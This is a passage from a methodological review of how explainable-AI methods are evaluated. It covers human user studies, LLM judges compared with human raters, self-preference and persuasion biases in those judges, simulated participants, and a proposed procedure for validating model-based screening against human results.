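A user study's result applies to a particular combination of users, task, interface, model and explanation, and changing just one of these can change the result. In Shu and colleagues' first study, people who saw explanations from ordinary language models correctly identified the author of a text only 51.3% of the time. In the later experiment, people's estimated accuracy was 63.7% with explanations from a model trained to help people decide, and 8 to 12 points lower with explanations produced in other ways. The first study therefore did not show that explanations cannot help with this task.

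Testing explanations on real tasks leaves less guesswork about whether a result will carry over to practice. *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (Chen and Talwalkar, 2023) reports a study in which professional fraud analysts reviewed real online transactions. Explanations from LIME and two similar methods did not lead to better decisions than showing the analysts only the model's score.

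The same article describes a proxy task for matching submitted papers with suitable reviewers. Standard explanation methods made people more confident but led to worse decisions. Another kind of highlight, which marked similar passages in the two documents, improved decisions even though it did not explain the model. In this case, people benefited more from help with the task than from information about the model. These results are good evidence about the methods and tasks tested, but they don't show that explanations are useless to fraud analysts in general, since a different method might have helped.

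Participants' backgrounds limit generalisation too. Peters and Carman (2024), in *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, found that 99 of 206 papers with user studies did not report their participants' country or region. In 87 of the other 107, all participants came from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries. Yet 75 of the 107 drew conclusions about people or users in general. Peters and Carman cite psychological research in which people from some other cultures explained behaviour more by social roles and circumstances than by a person's inner states. Whether this difference affects how people respond to AI explanations is largely untested.

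People also want different things from an explanation depending on its use. Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, surveyed 35 experts on explainable AI and 32 crowd workers with experience of investing. They rated how important 12 properties would be in various situations, from 1 to 5. These are some of the combined averages:

| Property | Learning what an AI can do | Making a decision with its help | Auditing it |
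|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 4.10 | 4.22 | 4.66 |
| Easy to understand | 4.24 | 4.07 | 3.60 |
| Covers everything the AI uses | 3.45 | 3.34 | 4.28 |
| Shows how certain the AI is | 4.24 | 4.31 | 4.06 |
| Fits what the user already knows | 3.69 | 3.43 | 3.27 |

Liao and colleagues use "coherence" to mean fit with prior beliefs. People rated faithfulness far above ease of understanding for auditing, but rated the two about equally for learning what an AI can do. So if newcomers in a study find an explanation clear, that is little reason to use it in an audit.

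The surveys were small and measured opinions, not behaviour. People may also be wrong about what would help them, as they were in several of the decision studies. The ratings are more useful for deciding what to test than for predicting which explanations will work.

### Which claims a study can support

Peters and Carman recommend reporting results in the past tense and naming the group, as in "participants preferred" instead of "people prefer". The claim should also match what the study measured.

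Claims that an effect will last need particular care. Wang and Baiocchi reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with how people's behaviour changes with repeated use. They distinguish between the effect of first using a tool, the effect of getting used to it, and the effect on people's own skills if they later lose access. To measure all three, they propose a trial in which some people always have the tool, some never do, and the rest gain or lose access at different times.

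| Claim | Can a user study support it? | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| People understood the explanation | Yes | Correct answers to questions about its content |
| People preferred it | Yes | Ratings or choices between it and realistic alternatives |
| It helped people predict the model | Yes | More accurate predictions on new inputs than without it |
| It helped people make better decisions | Yes | More correct decisions on the real task than with the AI's answers alone |
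| The explanation is faithful | No | Experiments on the model, such as changing one factor and checking whether the output changes |
| The effect will last | Not in a single session | Repeated measurements during normal use |
| Another model's explanations would have the same effect | Not with one model | A new study with explanations from the other model |

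## Using language models in place of human raters and participants

A good user study can need hundreds of participants, so some researchers use language models instead. Palta and colleagues paid about $1,000 for 3,000 human ratings. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) ran 24,560 simulated experiments for about $7.

A language model can replace a person in two ways. An LLM judge scores the explanation. For example, it might read a film review, the label "positive" and the highlighted words, then rate from 1 to 5 how convincing the highlight is. A simulated participant does the study task. It might use the highlight to predict the label of an edited review, and the researcher then checks that prediction against the classifier's output. Each use needs its own evidence, because a model could imitate people's opinions well and their performance badly, or the reverse.

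### LLM judges compared with people

In *Can LLM Assist in the Evaluation of the Quality of Machine Learning Explanations?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) gave the same tasks to 38 people and two language models, GPT-4o and Mistral-7.2B, collecting 38 responses from each model. Each task was to identify a flower as one of two iris species from four measurements. The flower came with a LIME explanation, with similar flowers from the training data, or with no explanation. After naming the species, people and models rated how understandable, satisfying, complete, useful and trustworthy the explanation was.

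Both people and the models gave the lowest ratings when there was no explanation. But people's ratings did not differ significantly between LIME and similar flowers on any of the five statements, while GPT-4o's differed on all five and Mistral's on four. A researcher with only GPT-4o's ratings would have reported that one type of explanation was clearly better, which the human data do not support.

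The differences between conditions in GPT-4o's ratings were significant partly because its responses hardly varied within each condition. The F statistic, which compares the differences between conditions with the variation within them, was between 21 and 30 for people's ratings and above 5,000 for GPT-4o's. Asking one model 38 times samples the same rater repeatedly, so a significance test on the responses shows that the model is consistent but doesn't show how a population of people would respond.

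The explanations affected people's accuracy in naming the species, but not GPT-4o's. GPT-4o may not have needed them, since the task also included the average measurements of each species. Wang and colleagues conclude that LLM judges are not yet ready to replace people.

*XAI-ARENA* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) tested a newer judge, GPT-5.4, on five explanation methods, including LIME, SHAP (which divides a prediction into contributions from each feature) and DiCE (which lists changes to the input that would alter the prediction). GPT-5.4 took the role of a developer, data scientist, manager or end user and rated each explanation from 1 to 7 on eight qualities.

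Forty-eight people rated six explanations of predictions about whether a telephone customer would leave. The main analysis used the four text-only explanations, two from SHAP and two from DiCE. Across the 32 combinations of explanation and quality, the average human and GPT-5.4 ratings had a correlation of 0.693.

This is weak evidence that GPT-5.4 can choose between explanations. Its ratings of text-only explanations averaged 5.70 for clarity and 2.89 for actionability. If people also find explanations clearer than they are actionable, the pooled correlation can be high even when GPT-5.4 ranks the four explanations wrongly on every quality. Calculating a separate correlation for each quality avoids this problem. These correlations ranged from 1.000 for simplicity and transparency to −0.894 for actionability. But with only four explanations, a random ranking would match perfectly one time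 in 24, so these figures are also very uncertain.

The comparison did not test whether GPT-5.4 rates explanations as people in each role would, either. GPT-5.4 rated simplicity 1.84 points lower in the role of an end user than in the role of a developer, but the researchers averaged its ratings across roles before comparing them with people's. Real end users might rate the explanations quite differently from GPT-5.4 in that role.

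Ratings also depend on which model is the judge. When Hu Fleischhauer and colleagues gave the same 9,988 prompts to other models, GPT-5.4's simplicity ratings correlated at 0.797 with those of Claude Opus 4.7, but at only 0.090 with those of Mistral Small 4.

One of the eight qualities was faithfulness, which GPT-5.4 had to rate without access to the model's workings. Its ratings of SHAP and LIME explanations had a correlation of −0.127 with the results of a test that removes features in order of their stated importance and measures how much the output changes. The explanation method accounted for about 87% of the variation in the faithfulness ratings. The prompt named the method, so GPT-5.4 may have been rating SHAP's reputation. Adding a plot to the text raised GPT-5.4's average ratings on all eight qualities, including faithfulness. Researchers who use a language model as a judge should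 hide the method's name where they can, and check whether the ratings change when they attach the wrong name.

### Persuasion, familiar wording and self-preference

An explanation can change a language model's rating of an answer, as it can a person's. Palta and colleagues repeated their experiment on arguments about commonsense answers, using 17 language models as raters, eight of them from OpenAI. The table shows how much GPT-4o's arguments changed the mean rating of an answer on the five-point scale.

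| Answer | Argument | Question set | People | OpenAI models | Other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | For | Social IQA | −0.26 | +0.26 | +0.42 |
| Correct | For | CommonsenseQA | −0.44 | +0.25 | +0.31 |
| Wrong | For | Social IQA | +0.47 | +0.88 | +0.82 |
| Wrong | For | CommonsenseQA | +0.45 | +1.03 | +0.92 |
| Correct | Against | Social IQA | −1.39 | −1.70 | −1.09 |
| Correct | Against | CommonsenseQA | −1.08 | −1.74 | −1.21 |

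Arguments for wrong answers raised the models' ratings about twice as much as people's, although both started from similar ratings. A model judge may therefore be more easily misled than a person by a convincing explanation of a wrong answer. As with human raters, the remedy is to get the judge's own answer before showing it the explanation.

Arguments against an answer moved the OpenAI models more than the others. Palta and colleagues suspect that the OpenAI models favoured these arguments because GPT-4o had written them. Such self-preference is hard to measure, because a judge may score its own text higher when that text is actually better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) separates bias from quality by subtracting a reference score from the judge's score. Suppose a judge gives its own responses 8 and other models' responses 6, a gap of 2 points. If the reference score for the judge's own responses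 is 7.5, the bias is 0.5. For explanations, the reference score would usually have to come from people.

Judges may also favour familiar wording. *Play Favorites* (2025) cites evidence that they give higher scores to text with low perplexity, meaning text that a language model can easily predict. Low perplexity probably doesn't fully explain their preferences. In *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026), a judge's choices between answers in different languages had a correlation of only about −0.3 to −0.4 with the difference in perplexity. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that judges favoured their own outputs even among the texts they could predict most easily. This preference was stronger when a judge recognised an output as its own.

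*Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites earlier work reporting that the bias can extend to related models, so it is safer to use a judge from a different developer than the models that wrote the explanations. These studies tested responses in general, including code and health advice, so the size of the bias for explanations is uncertain.

### Simulated participants in five earlier studies

The broadest test of simulated participants comes from Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026), in *Beyond Proxy Metrics*. They adapted five earlier human studies for 14 language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and checked whether the models' results put the explanation types in the same order as people's:

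- **Teaching.** People learned to predict whether someone was over the alcohol limit, with the help of different explanations. The models got an invented task with unnamed features, because they might have known the real formula.
- **Reliance.** People predicted incomes from census records, with or without an AI's advice and explanations.
- **Engagement.** People rated how likely they were to see a recommended film.
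- **Model improvement.** Seventy healthcare professionals edited training data to make a diabetes classifier more accurate.
- **Recourse.** People rated their willingness to make changes that would get a rejected loan approved.

| Task | Average correlation (95% interval) | Models whose own interval was entirely above zero |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching | 0.71 (0.57 to 0.82) | 11 of 14 |
| Reliance | 0.67 (0.44 to 0.80) | 8 of 14 |
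| Engagement | 0.76 (0.71 to 0.77) | 13 of 14 |
| Model improvement | 0.57 (0.21 to 0.64) | 5 of 14 |
| Recourse | 0.51 (0.48 to 0.54) | 14 of 14 |

The recourse figure shows that models, like the people in the original study, gave higher willingness ratings to smaller changes. It does not compare the models' ratings with people's.

The teaching, reliance and model improvement studies each compared only three conditions, which can be ordered in six ways. A random order would therefore correlate positively with the human one half the time and match it perfectly one time in six. This makes it less impressive that 12 of the 14 models had a positive correlation on model improvement, especially as similar models may share the same tendencies.

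The results for individual models on that task were very uncertain. Qwen3.5 122B reproduced the human order exactly, but its interval ran from −1.00 to 1.00, which includes every possible order. Claude Opus 4.8 had a correlation of −0.50, with an interval from −1.00 to 0.51. This is partly because the researchers measured accuracy on only 116 patients, so a single patient changed it by 0.86 percentage points. Some of the differences between conditions in the human study were also small.

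All these intervals also leave out uncertainty in the human order. In the teaching study, people's average accuracy in the three conditions was 63.6%, 61.4% and 59.0%. A repeat with new participants might produce a different order, so a model whose order differs from the published one is not necessarily wrong about people.

### When a simulated ranking keeps the human order

A simulated study can get every average wrong and still rank the explanations correctly. Let μᵢ and μⱼ be people's average results with two explanations, and let εᵢ and εⱼ be the model's errors, meaning its averages minus people's. Kenny and colleagues show that the model is certain to keep the human order if

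|εᵢ − εⱼ| < |μᵢ − μⱼ|

The difference between the model's errors must be smaller than the human gap. Suppose people's accuracy is 0.60 with one explanation and 0.64 with another:

| Model's errors | Model's averages | Same order as people? |
|---|---|---|
| +0.10 and +0.10 | 0.70 and 0.74 | Yes |
| +0.10 and +0.05 | 0.70 and 0.69 | No |
| +0.05 and +0.10 | 0.65 and 0.74 | Yes |

In the first row, the errors are large but equal, so they cancel. In the second, they differ by 0.05, more than the human gap of 0.04, and the ranking reverses. The third row also breaks the condition, but the ranking stays the same because the errors happen to widen the gap.

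Researchers cannot check this condition for a new explanation without human data, because calculating the errors requires people's averages. But the condition suggests that simulation should work best when the human difference is large. Kenny and colleagues found this pattern across 26 comparisons from four of the studies. The larger the human difference, the more models reproduced its direction, with a correlation of 0.54. Simulated participants are therefore least reliable for close comparisons, which take the most human participants to settle.

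Running the model more often does not solve this, because its ranking may settle on the wrong order. With 100 simulated responses per condition, the models recovered on average 93.4% of the pairwise orderings found in their own full data, and with 300, 96.7%. These figures measure only how quickly a model's ranking settles. In the second row of the example, more responses would only make the researcher more confident that 0.70 beats 0.69.

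### Tasks that models can do without help

A simulated participant that can already do the task cannot show what an explanation adds. In Kenny and colleagues' second reliance task, participants identified people's occupations from short biographies. The models did so well unaided that the researchers left this task out of their main results. The problem will probably grow as models improve.

*ConSim* had the same difficulty. Poché and colleagues tested explanations that describe a text classifier's reasoning through broader concepts instead of single words. GPT-4o-mini saw examples of the classifier's predictions with explanations, then predicted the classifier's output on new texts without explanations. When it saw the real class names, such as "Surgeon", the explanations made no detectable difference. They clearly helped only when the researchers replaced the names with labels such as "Class_0".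 This forced the model to use the explanations, but it also made the task less like a human user's, who would see the real names.

GPT-4o-mini and two Gemini models gave similar rankings to the methods for finding concepts, and all three put the same method first. Poché and colleagues acknowledge there is no proof that people would rank the methods the same way. This agreement makes it less likely that the result is a quirk of one model, but all three models could differ from people in the same way.

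A language model may predict individuals poorly even when its average results match theirs. In the January 2026 study by Hong and Roth, volunteers predicted GPT-4's yes-or-no answers. An LLM judge made the same prediction as the volunteers 60.1% of the time without explanations and 59.1% with them, while random guesses would match about half the time. Simulated participants are therefore unsuitable for studying which people an explanation misleads, or on which items.

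### What validation against people leaves out

Researchers usually validate a language model judge by checking that its scores match human ratings, but a judge that matches the ratings also repeats their errors. Participants in Levy and colleagues' study were barely better than chance at identifying which steps of a reasoning text had influenced later ones, and a judge that copied their answers perfectly would do no better. The correlation of 0.800 for faithfulness in *XAI-ARENA* has the same weakness, because neither GPT-5.4 nor the 48 participants could see how the model being explained had reached its predictions.

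Human ratings can validate a language model's judgments of how convincing people find an explanation, but validating its judgments of faithfulness requires cases where the cause of the explained answer is known. In the hint experiments, for example, the judge should give lower scores to explanations that omit the hint.

Simulated participants partly avoid this circularity, since researchers can compare their predictions with a classifier's real output. Accurate predictions show that the explanation contains information a language model can use. People may still find the explanation hard to follow, as they did with R1's traces in the study by Bhambri and colleagues.

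### A defensible procedure

Kenny and colleagues recommend using simulation alongside human studies. A researcher with 30 candidate explanation methods could proceed as follows:

1. **Choose the outcome first.** If the aim is better decisions, use simulated participants who make decisions. A judge's ratings of helpfulness would be a poor substitute, as human ratings have been.
2. **Screen all 30 with models.** Use models from at least two developers, hide the methods' names and shuffle the order. Include some deliberately bad explanations, such as placebos and arguments for wrong answers, to check that they score badly. Record the exact model versions and prompts.
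3. **Test a few methods on people.** Use the same task and items, and recruit people like the intended users. Include one or two methods that the models ranked low, because otherwise the study cannot reveal whether the screening rejected good ones.
4. **Report how well the models matched people.** Give this separately for each quality or outcome, and beside the agreement between people on the same items.
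5. **Base claims about people on the human results.** If the models and the people disagree about two methods, the models' larger sample is no reason to prefer their answer.

The comparison in the fourth step has to be fair, since an average of several people's ratings, like a merged highlight, is easier to match than one person's. If the ratings of any two people have a correlation of r, one person's ratings and the average of k others will have a correlation of

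r / √((1 + (k − 1) × r) / k)

If the correlation between two individual raters is 0.4, the correlation between one person and the average of five others is about 0.55. A judge whose ratings correlate at 0.55 with a five-person average therefore matches people about as well as one more human rater would. Comparing its 0.55 with the 0.4 between individuals would make it look better than a person.
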